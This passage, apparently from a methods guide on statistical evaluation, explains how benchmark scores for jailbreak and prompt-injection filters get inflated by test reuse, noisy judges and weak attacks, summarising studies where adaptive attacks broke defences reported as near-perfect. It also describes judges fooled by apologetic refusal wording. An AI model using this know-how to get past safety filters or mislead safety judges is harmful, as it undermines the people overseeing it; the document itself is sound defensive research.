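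The strict option is to use the full noise and the full count, as in the first row, and sometimes it is the only option the records allow. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) deflated its trading results using the theoretical variance of a Sharpe ratio and all 545 trials in its ledger, because most of those trials had been scored on other measures and a common spread could not be calculated. With only 139 days of test data, the hurdle was a Sharpe ratio of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 per year, and none of the strategies came close to it.

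### Similar models and repeated use of a test set

Agreement between models also limits the harm from using one test set many times. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes had been independent. The disagreement rate was therefore 15% instead of 38%, and by the formula above the usable noise was at most about 63% of the independent value. Models from large automated searches on a second image dataset were also very similar.

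Mania and colleagues used this similarity to improve a standard guarantee. With 50,000 test images and models of typical accuracy, the usual calculation allows about 257,000 models before the chance that any score is off by more than one point exceeds 5%. Taking similarity into account allows about four times as many. This gain is small, because the margin of error grows so slowly with the number of models that allowing four times as many is equivalent to reducing the error by only about 5%. The guarantee also covers the error that all models share, which cancels when a team only wants to rank its filters, so similarity improves the guarantee less than it improves a ranking.

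They also distinguish between models fixed before the test and models that developers adjust after seeing earlier scores. For k models fixed in advance, the error grows roughly as √(log k / n), which is the growth assumed in the calculations for the 120 filters. If developers use each score to design the next model, the error can in the worst case grow as √(k/n), which is much faster. Similarity between the models reduces the error in that case too, and in practice the error is usually far below the worst case. But if a team reads the failed prompts after every run and patches its filter against them, the 120 filters are not fixed in advance. The team's hurdle should then be higher than 82.3%, and the disagreement rate can't be used to calculate how much higher.

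## Jailbreak benchmarks: noise from prompts, judges and sampling

So far, each attack on the 120 filters has either clearly failed or clearly succeeded. In real jailbreak tests, a chatbot may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Testing 120 filters on 500 prompts also produces 60,000 answers, so an automated judge, usually another language model, has to classify them as harmful or harmless. A score therefore contains errors from the choice of prompts, from randomness in the answers and from the judge. More testing reduces most of these errors, but some of the judge's errors remain however large the test is.

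### Test sets of 100 to 500 prompts

Beyer and colleagues found that common jailbreak sets hold only 100 to 500 harmful prompts. They calculated that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the success rate has a standard deviation of 4.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Researchers often use only part of a set to save computing time, and many don't explain how they chose that part.

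Small test sets can leave a comparison between models undecided. OpenAI reported that its reasoning model o1 refused more harmful prompts and wrongly refused fewer harmless ones than earlier models. Beyer and colleagues estimated from the published chart that o1 responded correctly to 274 of 313 harmful prompts and 232 of 250 harmless ones, compared with 247 and 222 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If we treat the two models' results as independent, the gap is about 2.9 standard errors on harmful prompts but about 1.5 on harmless ones. The public tests alone don't establish that o1 was better on both kinds of prompt, although Beyer and colleagues accept the claim because OpenAI also ran larger internal tests.

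Configurations tested on the same prompts share most of the error that comes from the choice of prompts. Adding prompts reduces this error, but repeating the same ones does not. Beyer and colleagues note that the common prompt sets consist mainly of short English requests with a repetitive structure. A larger set of such requests would measure robustness to them more precisely, but it would not make the test representative.

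### The same prompt, asked again

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small chatbots, 20 times each, once for each combination of five random seeds and four temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of words is. A judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the chatbot, 18% to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 runs. The average was 24.9%, but it fell to 11.4% when partial answers counted as refusals.

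For one chatbot, a single answer matched the majority verdict of all 20 answers on 92.5% of the requests. A benchmark score based on single answers can be less than 7.5 points off, because lucky refusals and unlucky answers partly cancel out. Larsen used plain requests, so the figures could differ for jailbreaks.

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested jailbreaks with four attack methods, five chatbots and two judges. They counted a jailbreak as successful only if it passed all of a set number of checks. Requiring ten passes instead of one reduced the attack success rate by 12 to 24 points. The reduction disappeared when they set the judge's temperature to zero, so they attribute it to the judge's randomness. Rerunning an attack with a new seed changed the success rate by up to 20 points in most cases and by 50 in one. They attribute part of the 50-point change to testing only ten prompts,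 although their appendix gives the number as 1,000.

Monteuuis and colleagues call the single-check figure inflated, but requiring an attack to pass ten times changes what the score measures. Suppose a filter always stops 70% of the attack prompts, never stops 10%, and stops each of the other 20% half the time. With one attempt per prompt, the filter's robust accuracy is 80%. If an attack counts only when it succeeds on all ten attempts, robust accuracy is about 90%, and if one success in ten is enough, it is about 70%. The ten-out-of-ten rule therefore overstates the filter's robustness, because an attacker usually needs only one usable answer.

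The rule can also change which attack looks stronger. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, one attack led another by 32 points under the original settings and trailed it by 50 when each could produce at most five answers. (The change also reduced the number of separate searches that the first attack ran, so the limit on answers may not be the only cause.)

Once the team has fixed the rule, using more prompts or more answers per prompt averages out the randomness in the answers. Each configuration produces its own answers, so this noise isn't shared and can determine which configuration scores best. The attack's randomness is also separate if the team reruns the attack for each filter, but the filters share it if the team generates the attack prompts once and reuses them.

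### How often the judge is wrong

The simplest judges look for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tried one on attacks that translate a request into a less common language, using 50 requests and three chatbots. The attack success rate was 96.0% with the phrase check and 2.7% with a language model that graded the content. For one chatbot, 31 of the 50 selected answers just translated the request back into English.

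Judges that read the content also disagree. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four of them on 596 answers that three people had each labelled. One was a classifier trained for this task as part of HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The others were small general-purpose language models with grading instructions. Gao's figures imply that the human majority called 270 of the answers harmful, which makes it possible to calculate how many each judge flagged:

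| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Flagged answers that were harmful | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

A defended chatbot that gave exactly these answers would score 47% robust accuracy with the classifier as judge and 97% with the smallest model as judge. Gao didn't tune the grading instructions, and better ones might have improved the three general models' grading.

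Newer and larger judges disagree too. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used five recent models from different companies to judge 6,840 jailbreak attempts. Four of them each classified between 58.3% and 66.5% of the attempts as harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash classified 20.0%. The study counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judges classify it as harmful.

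*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on harder cases. Its 6,642 human-labelled answers came from 100 HarmBench requests, five attacks and four chatbots, and a first judge had already flagged them all as harmful. The paper's counts and percentages are inconsistent on how many were actually harmful. On a balanced subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, four other judges did little better than chance on average. The HarmBench classifier was right on 90% of the answers in Gao's study, but here it was right on only 45% of one chatbot's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's.

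The two studies are compatible. Gao's set probably includes many plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, whereas a judge had already flagged every answer in the larger set as harmful. Accuracy near chance therefore applies to doubtful answers, not to a whole test, but those answers can decide a close comparison. In one example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms. Adding more judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all the judges were wrong.

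Running the same judge again on the same answer also helps little. When Larsen's chatbots produced identical text twice, the judge's verdicts differed in only 0.44% of pairs for one chatbot and 3.61% for another. Most of the judge's errors are consistent, so a second check will usually repeat them. New answers to the same prompt help if the judge's errors vary from answer to answer, and new prompts help more reliably.

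Averaging does not remove a judge's steady rate of error, which shifts the score. Human checks in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) showed that one judge often labelled refusals as compliance and rarely did the reverse. Such a judge makes every defence look weaker than it is, but it doesn't change their ranking if its error rates are the same for all of them. Human labels can also be wrong, so *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' "agreement" with people rather than their correctness.

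The same judge should score the baseline and the new filter, at the same time if possible. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that companies may change the proprietary models that researchers use as judges. A baseline score from last year may therefore come from a different judge.

### The variance of a score from 200 prompts

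The random errors can be added up. With n prompts and g answers per prompt,

variance of the score = A/n + (B + C)/(n × g)

A is the variance between prompts, B is the variance from randomness in the answers, and C is the variance from judge errors that change from one answer to the next. With one answer per prompt, the three add up to the p(1 − p) in the standard error of a pass/fail score, where p is now the average score the judge would give. The formula assumes the judge's errors are independent. If the judge makes the same mistake on every answer to a prompt, that error belongs in A.

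Take the filter from the earlier example, which always stops 70% of the prompts, never stops 10%, and stops the other 20% half the time. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and misses 10% of harmful ones. The average recorded score is then 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 78%, two points below the true 80%. The chance that the judge passes an answer is 95% for the prompts the filter always stops, 10% for those it never stops and 52.5% for the rest. The variance of these chances across prompts, A, is 0.079. The variance from sampling answers, B, is 0.036, and the variance from judge errors, C, is 0.056.

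The table shows the standard errors in percentage points for 200 prompts and for two ways of collecting five times as many answers:

| Source of error | 200 prompts, 1 answer each | 200 prompts, 5 answers each | 1,000 prompts, 1 answer each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts drawn | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Randomness in answers | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Varying judge errors | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total standard error | 2.9 | 2.2 | 1.3 |
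| Steady shift from the judge | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

New prompts are clearly the better use of 1,000 answers when estimating one filter's robust accuracy, but more answers per prompt can work just as well when choosing among equal filters on the same prompts. If all the filters have trouble with the same prompts, the prompt error cancels out and only B and C affect which filter wins. Collecting five answers per prompt reduces their combined standard error from 2.1 points to 1.0, the same as using five times as many prompts. The inflation for the best of 120 then falls from 5.5 points to 2.5.

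Two identical copies of this filter, each answering every prompt once, would get different verdicts on about 18% of the prompts. A measured disagreement rate already includes this noise.

### A judge that favours one style of refusal

The steady two-point shift leaves a ranking unchanged only if it is the same for every filter, and often it isn't. Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on more than five million answers and found that the attack success rates they gave differed by up to 25 points on individual attacks and up to 24 points on individual models. The four models in that comparison all came from the same base model, so differences in later training were enough to change how the judges scored them. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges differed by about 30% on two of the chatbots.

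Wording that resembles a refusal can have a large effect on a judge's verdict. Gao took harmful answers that each judge had correctly flagged and added a polite refusal sentence without removing the harmful content. The three general models changed their verdict in 39% to 88% of cases, but the HarmBench classifier did so in only 0.4%. A defence could benefit from this by accident, for instance if its training teaches the chatbot to apologise before giving a harmful answer. Judges' errors can also count against a defence. Beyer and colleagues cite earlier work in which a judge raised more false alarms on models trained with one defence than on the baselines.

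Such differences don't always change the conclusion. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a person labelled 250 answers from four experimental conditions. Replacing the judge's labels with the human ones would have raised the attack success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lowered it by 3.4 in another, without reversing any of the main comparisons. Still, the 10.6-point gap between those two changes is about twice the winning filter's lead in the running example.

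Suppose all 120 filters have a true robust accuracy of 80%, but ten of them produce apologetic answers. The judge misses 30% of harmful answers from those ten and 10% from the others. The ten filters will score 82% on average and the other 110 will score 78%. With 200 shared prompts, one of the ten will win roughly 90% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, one of them will almost always win, because the larger test reduces the noise but leaves the four-point advantage.

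Deflation doesn't correct for this. With 2,000 prompts and a baseline that the judge scores at 78%, the hurdle for 120 trials is 79.8%. The winner will score about 83.1%, so its deflated value will be above 99.9% even though the filter is no better than the baseline. If the team entered a million trials into the formula, the hurdle would rise only to 81.3%, and the winner's deflated value would still be about 96%.

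Correcting for the judge's false alarms doesn't help either. Both Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Here that would raise the robustness of the apologetic filters to 86% and of the others to 82%, leaving the same four-point gap. The advantage comes from harmful answers that the judge missed, and precision doesn't account for those. Gao acknowledges this limit for judges that miss many harmful answers.

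If the team knows both error rates for a particular filter, it can recover the true score:

true robust accuracy = (recorded score − miss rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate − miss rate)

For an apologetic filter this gives (0.82 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.05 − 0.30), or 80%. But if the team uses the 10% miss rate it measured on ordinary filters, the formula gives 84.7%, which makes the false lead larger. So the team needs to measure the error rates separately for each filter it compares.

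People must read the answers that the judge passed to find the harmful ones it missed. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* cover only flagged answers, so they can't be used to estimate how much harm the first judge missed. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 examples by hand for each new defence. In a 200-prompt test, a sample of 100 passed answers would contain about seven harmful ones for an apologetic filter and about three for an ordinary one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Reading all of the roughly 320 passed answers from the winner and the baseline would reveal about 12 missed harmful answers for the winner and four for the baseline, enough to explain the whole four-point lead.

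## Defences that scored well until a stronger attack was tried

A test attack can favour some defences over others, just as a judge can. If the threat model permits stronger attacks than the one used, every defence looks more robust than it is, and the defences that happen to stop the attack used gain the most. This error can be far larger than selection inflation. Choosing the best of 100 equally good filters adds about 4.5 points when each is tested on its own 500 prompts, but some published defences lost 50 or 90 points of robust accuracy when other researchers tried stronger attacks.

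An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the particular defence under test. A static attack uses a fixed set of hostile inputs chosen without regard to that defence.

### Reported and re-tested scores

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-tested thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, nearly all of them for image classifiers. Almost all the original papers had tried some adaptive attack, but the new attacks defeated every defence. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen to cover different ideas and published all the results, so these aren't just the worst cases from a longer list.

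Four years later, the developers of a defence called Sabre claimed that attacks succeeded on only 11% of images, compared with 29% against the best earlier defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found an error in the code that ran the test. When he corrected one line, robust accuracy fell to 0%. The developers revised the code three times, and he broke each new version. The original paper contained a sign that one of its attacks wasn't testing robustness. On a speech dataset, Sabre was more accurate under that attack (95.4%) than under no attack (83.6%).

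Language-model defences have followed the same pattern. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in text that a model reads while working for a user, such as a web page or e-mail. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but under adaptive attacks the rate was above 90% for most of the twelve. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested ten defences for agents, which are language models that can act through tools such as e-mail or a bank account.

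The table shows some of the drops in score, with attack success rates converted to robust accuracy. The image results are for CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs.

| Defence | Re-tested | Earlier robust accuracy | Robust accuracy on re-test | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All (images) | 2020 | 50.0% | 0.16% | 50 |
| Error-correcting codes (images) | 2020 | 57% | under 5% | over 52 |
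| Ensemble diversity (images) | 2020 | 48.4% | 0% | 48 |
| ME-Net (images) | 2020 | 50% | 32% | 18 |
| Mixup inference (images) | 2020 | about 57% | 43.9% | 13 |
| Sabre (images) | 2024 | 89% | 0% | 89 |
| MetaSecAlign (prompt injection) | 2025 | 98% | 4% | 94 |
| Spotlighting (prompt injection) | 2025 | up to 99% | under 5% | about 94 |
| PIGuard (prompt injection) | 2026 | 100% | 72% | 28 |

The earlier figures for Spotlighting and PIGuard come from a static attack that the re-testers ran themselves, not from the defences' developers. The tasks and threat models also differ between rows, so the table can't be used to rank the defences.

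Picking the best of many results can't produce drops this large. If a team tested 100 defences that each had a true robust accuracy of 4%, using a separate set of 500 prompts for each, the best would score about 6% on average, far below the 98% that MetaSecAlign had reported.

Weak attacks also rank defences in the wrong order. The k-Winners Take All and ME-Net classifiers in the table each combined a new idea with adversarial training, and the new idea seemed to help. Under the stronger attacks, both did worse than adversarial training alone. ME-Net scored 32%, while the same kind of classifier with only adversarial training scored over 40%. Mixup inference still beat its baseline, but its lead shrank from about 14.5 points to 1.4.

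### Defences that held, and attacks that may have been too weak

PIGuard, a classifier that looks for injected instructions, shows how much a score depends on the attack. The static attacks had a 0% success rate against it. Ma and colleagues raised the rate to 28% with an attacker who could see only whether each attempt had worked. Nasr and colleagues reached 71% with an attacker who also received the classifier's confidence score. The two tests also differed in other ways, and none of the three rates alone measures PIGuard's robustness.

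In other tests from 2026, high scores also seldom survived stronger attacks. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that use websites. Their attacks succeeded on average 91.87% of the time across ten defence configurations for agents that work from screenshots, and 91.99% across eleven for agents that can also read the page's elements. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues had earlier defeated all eight defences they examined, with attack success rates above 50%.

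Some defences withstood stronger attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to try more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations meant to keep secrets from leaking. Every configuration that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter that used ordinary program code to check the model's answers leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Of five defences with very low static attack success rates, only Progent, which limits the actions an agent may take, also withstood the adaptive attack of Ma and colleagues. These results are more informative than a good static score, though each covers only one attacker.

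A defence can also appear to hold because the adaptive attack was poor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a preliminary result, with a sample size of three, in which the attack success rate against one defence fell from 4.2% under the static attack to 2.6% under the adaptive one. The fall may be noise, but it may also mean that the adaptive attack was poor, because an attack built for a defence should nearly always do better than one that ignores it, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. *APEX* (2026) describes a more careful response. Its developers tried the attack from *AutoDojo* on a newer model, found that it barely improved on the original attacks, and left it out of their reported stress tests for that reason.

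### Why a larger test doesn't help

The safety team's filters can show why deflation misses this problem. Write the score of filter i as

score = Rᵢ + Bᵢ + Eᵢ

where Rᵢ is the filter's robust accuracy against the strongest attack the threat model permits, Bᵢ is the number of points by which the test attack overstates it, and Eᵢ is the luck of the test. Deflation estimates how large the luckiest E is likely to be. It treats B as if it were real robustness, because both remain when the team repeats the test with new prompts and the same attack.

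As with a judge's errors, any part of B that all the filters share cancels when the team compares them. But B varies, since some filters happen to recognise the style of the test attack and others don't. Suppose true robustness has a standard deviation of 1 point across the filters, B has a standard deviation of 5 points, and luck on shared prompts has the 0.89 points calculated earlier. If the three are independent and normal, each contributes to the winner's average lead over the field in proportion to its variance:

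| Search | Winner's average lead (points) | Real robustness | Weak attack | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 filters, 500 prompts | 13.3 | 0.5 | 12.4 | 0.4 |
| 120 filters, 5,000 prompts | 13.1 | 0.5 | 12.6 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 filters, 500 prompts | 16.8 | 0.6 | 15.7 | 0.5 |

Testing with ten times as many prompts almost eliminates the luck but does not reduce the error from the weak attack. Searching more filters increases that error, because one of them is more likely to be very good at stopping the test attack and nothing else. The first search gives the team only 0.5 points of real improvement, although the most robust of the 120 filters is about 2.6 points better than the average.

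The deflated value does not reflect this. If the filters average 80%, the same as the baseline, the first winner scores 93.3% against a hurdle of 82.3%, and its deflated value is above 99.9%. With 5,000 prompts it would be higher still. Similarly, if the attacks were independent, zero leaks in 15,000 attacks puts the 95% upper limit on the leak rate at about 0.02%. That limit is very precise, but it applies only to one automated attacker, and another might find a way through on the first day.

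Developers can run this kind of search without meaning to. A team that keeps patching its filter until an attack stops working has searched for a filter that defeats that attack. Each later revision of Sabre responded to Carlini's previous attack, and his next attack broke it.

A stronger attack removes only one kind of bias. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) examined a guardrail, a check added around a language model, using the same attack, prompts and judge throughout. The measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending on what text the guardrail could read while it was being scored. An adaptive attack wouldn't have revealed this dependence.

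### Checkpoints chosen on the test set

Rice and colleagues found that the leading result from TRADES relied on a checkpoint chosen on the test images, and they also measured how much this raises robust accuracy. They set aside 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images as a validation set and used them to choose a checkpoint, which had a robust accuracy of 53.1% on the test images. The checkpoint that did best on the test images scored 53.3%, so choosing on the test set added 0.2 percentage points.

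The formula for separate tests would have predicted a larger gain, about 1.25 points for the best of 100 equal checkpoints, since CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images give a standard error of 0.50 points at this accuracy. But these checkpoints came from one training run, shared their test images and differed in real quality, all of which reduce the inflation. The 0.2-point figure comes from a single run and is only a rough guide, but it is further evidence that most of the 6.5-point gap between the best and last TRADES checkpoints was real.

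A small change in the attack changed the score more than selection did. Rice and colleagues found that their version of a standard attack was slightly more effective than the one used to evaluate TRADES. It lowered the score of a plain adversarially trained classifier by 0.9 points, from 57.7% to 56.8%, even though the two versions were supposed to be the same attack.

Checkpoint selection distorted comparisons between methods because it was applied unevenly, which has little to do with luck. TRADES reported 56.6% using its best checkpoint, and people regarded that as a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues also selected the best checkpoint for plain adversarial training, it scored 57.7% under the same attack. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the recent improvements. A new method therefore needs to be compared with a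 baseline that has been tuned just as much, including in the choice of checkpoint.

The same caution applies to one of their own results. Training with extra unlabelled images produced a checkpoint with 59.8% robust accuracy, well above the 53.1% from ordinary early stopping. But the 59.8% is the best score on the test set, whereas the 53.1% comes from a checkpoint chosen on validation images. The scores with extra images also varied widely late in training, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points over the last five rounds. Test noise on 10,000 images is far too small to explain swings that large, so the classifier must have been changing. Choosing on validation images could probably have found a good checkpoint too, but we can't tell from the published figure how accurate it would have been.

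### RobustBench and its standard attack

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for image classifiers launched in 2020, tests every entry with the same standard attack, AutoAttack, so developers can't improve their position by choosing a weak attack or running a strong one badly. AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings. An image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier gets it right under all four, which is the minimum over attacks described earlier.

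A defence can still resist a fixed attack without being robust to stronger ones. RobustBench therefore restricts the kinds of defence it accepts. For example, it excludes classifiers that make random choices when they classify an image, because AutoAttack's standard version can greatly overstate their robustness. It also flags entries whose AutoAttack score may be unreliable, and lists a lower score if someone finds a stronger attack on an entry.

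AutoAttack's designers described it as a complement to adaptive attacks, not a replacement. The Sabre paper claimed robustness to adaptive attacks, but Sabre's developers told Carlini they had meant AutoAttack. A good AutoAttack score is a reasonable minimum for a new image defence, but a defence that works in an unusual way also needs to be tested with an attack designed for it.

The leaderboard doesn't correct for the number of configurations tried. The test images and AutoAttack are both public, so developers can score as many configurations as they like before submitting one, and readers can't tell how many they tried. The large test set limits how much this inflates the best score. If 100 classifiers all had a true robust accuracy of 70%, the best would score little more than a percentage point above that even if each were tested on separate images, and the gain would be smaller on shared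 images. It would still be enough to reorder entries a few tenths of a point apart.

### Strengthen the attack, then deflate

A team should therefore improve its attack before it calculates a hurdle. Deflating scores from a weak attack wastes effort and may eliminate the wrong filters, since the most robust filter might have scored only moderately well against that attack.

Few teams have the resources to run a strong adaptive attack on 120 filters. The safety team could first test them all with an attack that needs little compute, keep five, and run the strong attack only on those and the baseline. The five should differ in design, because the five highest scorers may all rely on the same trick for stopping the first attack.

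Suppose the strong attack lowers the baseline's robust accuracy from 80% to 55%, measured on 500 new prompts, and the finalists still disagree with each other and with the baseline on 8% of prompts. The expected largest of five standard normal draws is 1.16, so the hurdle is 55 + 1.16 × 0.89 = 56.0%. If the best finalist scores 60%, it beats the hurdle by about 3.2 standard errors, and the deflated value is about 99.9%. The number of trials is five rather than 120 because the final prompts are new, so luck from the first round doesn't carry over. If the team had reused the first-round prompts, it could not safely have counted only five trials.

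The comparison is fair only if the attacker puts the same effort into breaking every finalist and the baseline. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack that seemed most likely to work, which is the right way to find out whether a defence can be broken. They also followed each original paper's test procedure, and warn that their scores may therefore not be comparable between defences.

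Nobody can be sure that an attack is strong enough, but some checks are easy to run. A defence should score lower under attack than without one, and lower under an adaptive attack than under a static one. More computing time should eventually stop making a difference, although this check can mislead. As Tramèr and colleagues strengthened their attack on the ensemble-diversity defence, the defence's score fell from 48% to 26%, 20% and then 10%. At that point more computing time had no effect, but other changes to the attack lowered the score to 0%.

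Human attackers are a useful final check, because a defence's robustness score is probably too high even when it comes from a good automated attack. On a selected set of cases, the automated attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their public competition collectively succeeded every time.

### When the lowest of many runs is too low

A team that takes this advice too far can make a defence look worse than it is, which is the reverse of selection inflation. If the team runs 20 equally strong attacks, each on its own 500 prompts, against a filter with a true robust accuracy of 80%, the lowest of the 20 scores will average 80 − 1.87 × 1.79 = 76.7%.

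The error can be much larger when the team takes the minimum separately for each item and the defence behaves randomly. One of the thirteen defences in the 2020 re-test misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, purely because of its own random numbers. Suppose a similar classifier always fails on 20% of attacked images, and on each of the other 80% it has a 5% chance of a random mistake in every run. Its robust accuracy in a single run is 0.80 × 0.95 = 76%. If the team runs the attack 20 times and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives every run, the score is

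0.80 × 0.95²⁰ = 28.7%

The attack found nothing new in those 20 runs. It only gave the classifier 20 chances to make a mistake.

The correct robustness figure depends on the threat model. It is 28.7% if an attacker can submit the same image 20 times and needs only one success, and Tramèr and colleagues treat such random mistakes as a weakness. If the attacker gets one try, the figure is 76%, so the 28.7% minimum understates robustness by 47 points.

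If the attacker gets only one try, the team can use the many runs to find the most damaging version of each image, then score those versions in new runs. In this example, the new runs would average 76% again because the earlier failures happened by chance. If the attack had found a real weakness, the score would stay low.

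## How to count and report trials

Calculating a hurdle requires knowing how many configurations the team tried. A team that counts from memory will probably forget many of its failures. It can avoid this by keeping a trial ledger, a record of every trial and its score, updated as the work goes on. Published ledgers are rare, but there are two recent ones from trading research.

### Two ledgers from trading research

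*Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, a paper dated November 2026, tests whether language models can trade profitably on company news. The researchers logged every variant they evaluated, including news filters, ways of presenting the news to the models, the models themselves, baselines and trading strategies. The ledger held 545 trials when they evaluated their planned strategies. They then searched the test data for patterns they hadn't planned to look for, logged those attempts too, and deflated the exploratory strategies' results to account for all 1,620 trials.

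The planned strategy with the highest deflated value had an annualised Sharpe ratio of 1.50 after costs. Its deflated value was 2.4% with 545 trials. The same formula would give about 1% with 1,620 trials, and about 87% if the researchers had tried only this strategy, so it would fail a 95% test at any count.

The count of 545 is also stricter than necessary, because it includes choices the researchers made on 2025 data while the 2026 test data stayed locked. Luck on the 2025 data could not carry over into the 2026 scores, so counting only the strategies scored on the 2026 data would have been enough.

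A ledger can still have gaps if people decide what goes into it. Gençay removed that choice in his system for designing trading strategies with a language model. The model can get a score only by submitting a strategy to a single evaluation program, which also writes the ledger, so every scored strategy is recorded. In his main search, the model proposed 100 strategies, of which 99 were valid. The ledger also counted comparison strategies, which brought the total to 102 trials. The winner had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 against a hurdle of 1.21, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 86%. On later data, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

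The guarantee covers one search at a time. Gençay also ran a smaller search five times, with 18 trials each time, and deflated each winner for 18 trials. That is correct for judging each search separately, but anyone who reported only the best of the five winners would need to count all 90 trials, which would put the hurdle over a third farther from the baseline.

López de Prado argued in *A Data Science Solution to the Multiple-Testing Crisis in Financial Research* (2019) that researchers should disclose the results they discarded. He showed how to do this with a real investment strategy, and used the discarded results to estimate its deflated Sharpe ratio. This is more useful than a bare count of trials because readers can also see how widely the scores varied and how similar the trials were.

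Readers can learn little from a bare count of trials. *Machine Learning Enhanced Multi-Factor Quantitative Trading*, for example, reports about 50 "effective configurations" and lists the kinds of settings that varied. It also says that a fast backtest makes it possible to explore 20 configurations a day, and that development took 14 months. At that pace, 50 configurations would take less than three days. The count may leave out runs scored on other data or treat similar runs as one, but readers can't check. If the true number were 1,000, the hurdle would rise from a Sharpe ratio of 0.93 to about 1.33, and the deflated value would fall from about 88%, as recalculated earlier, to about 69%.

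### Which runs count

A trial is a configuration whose score someone saw and could have reported. A run therefore counts, however badly it did, if its score might have appeared in the paper had it been the highest.

Abandoned runs count as trials, because the team would have kept them if they had scored well. A filter that the team drops after 100 of the 500 prompts also counts as a whole trial, because with better luck on those 100 the team would have tested it on the rest.

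A run that crashes before it produces a score doesn't count as a trial. When Gençay repeated his main search with a different language model, the system rejected 20 of its 100 proposals as invalid without evaluating them, so they never entered the ledger. People tend to suspect a bug when a score is surprisingly low but accept a surprisingly high score. If a team reruns only its disappointing filters, each rerun counts as another trial because it is another chance at a high score.

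Every random seed counts as a trial if the team might report the best one. If the team decides in advance to report the average of three seeds, the three runs count as one trial. In the running example, this reduces the count from 120 to 40, and averaging also reduces the noise. With separate prompts for every run, the hurdle falls from 84.6% to 82.2%. However, the average describes the training method, not any single filter. If the company installs the best of the three seeds, it can't quote that seed's score as if it had chosen the seed in advance.

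Each checkpoint that the team scored on the test prompts counts as a trial. Some training scripts plot test accuracy after every round. Each point on such a plot is a trial, even if nobody planned to choose a checkpoint that way, because the developers have seen the whole curve. A checkpoint that the script picks using validation prompts adds only one trial.

Every scored edit to a system prompt is a trial, even if it changes only one word, but ten edits followed by one test count as one trial. Even a complete count sets the hurdle too low if the developers read the failed attack prompts before each edit.

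### Judges, thresholds and baselines

Changes to the scoring multiply the number of trials. In a finance example from the course slides *Week 10*, 200 trading signals, five cost assumptions and three rebalancing schedules make 3,000 trials. If the safety team scores its 120 filters with two judges and could report either set of results, it has 240 trials. The count stays at 120 if the team replaces the first judge because its scores didn't match human labels, and makes that decision before seeing which filters score best under the new judge.

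Each threshold tried for when a filter blocks a message also counts as a trial. A team that tries 20 thresholds per filter and reports the best result has 20 trials per filter. If the permitted refusal rate on harmless messages fixes the threshold, it adds no trials to the count.

A baseline isn't a trial, because nobody would report it as the new defence. Gençay still deflated his benchmarks by the search's trial count, which gave a portfolio holding every stock in equal amounts a deflated value of 45%. He points out that this is too strict for benchmarks nobody had searched for. The same portfolio gets 99% when treated as a single trial. He excluded one strategy from the ledger because he had given it the next day's returns as a demonstration and would never have reported it as a discovery. Its enormous Sharpe ratio would also have distorted the spread he used to calculate the hurdle.

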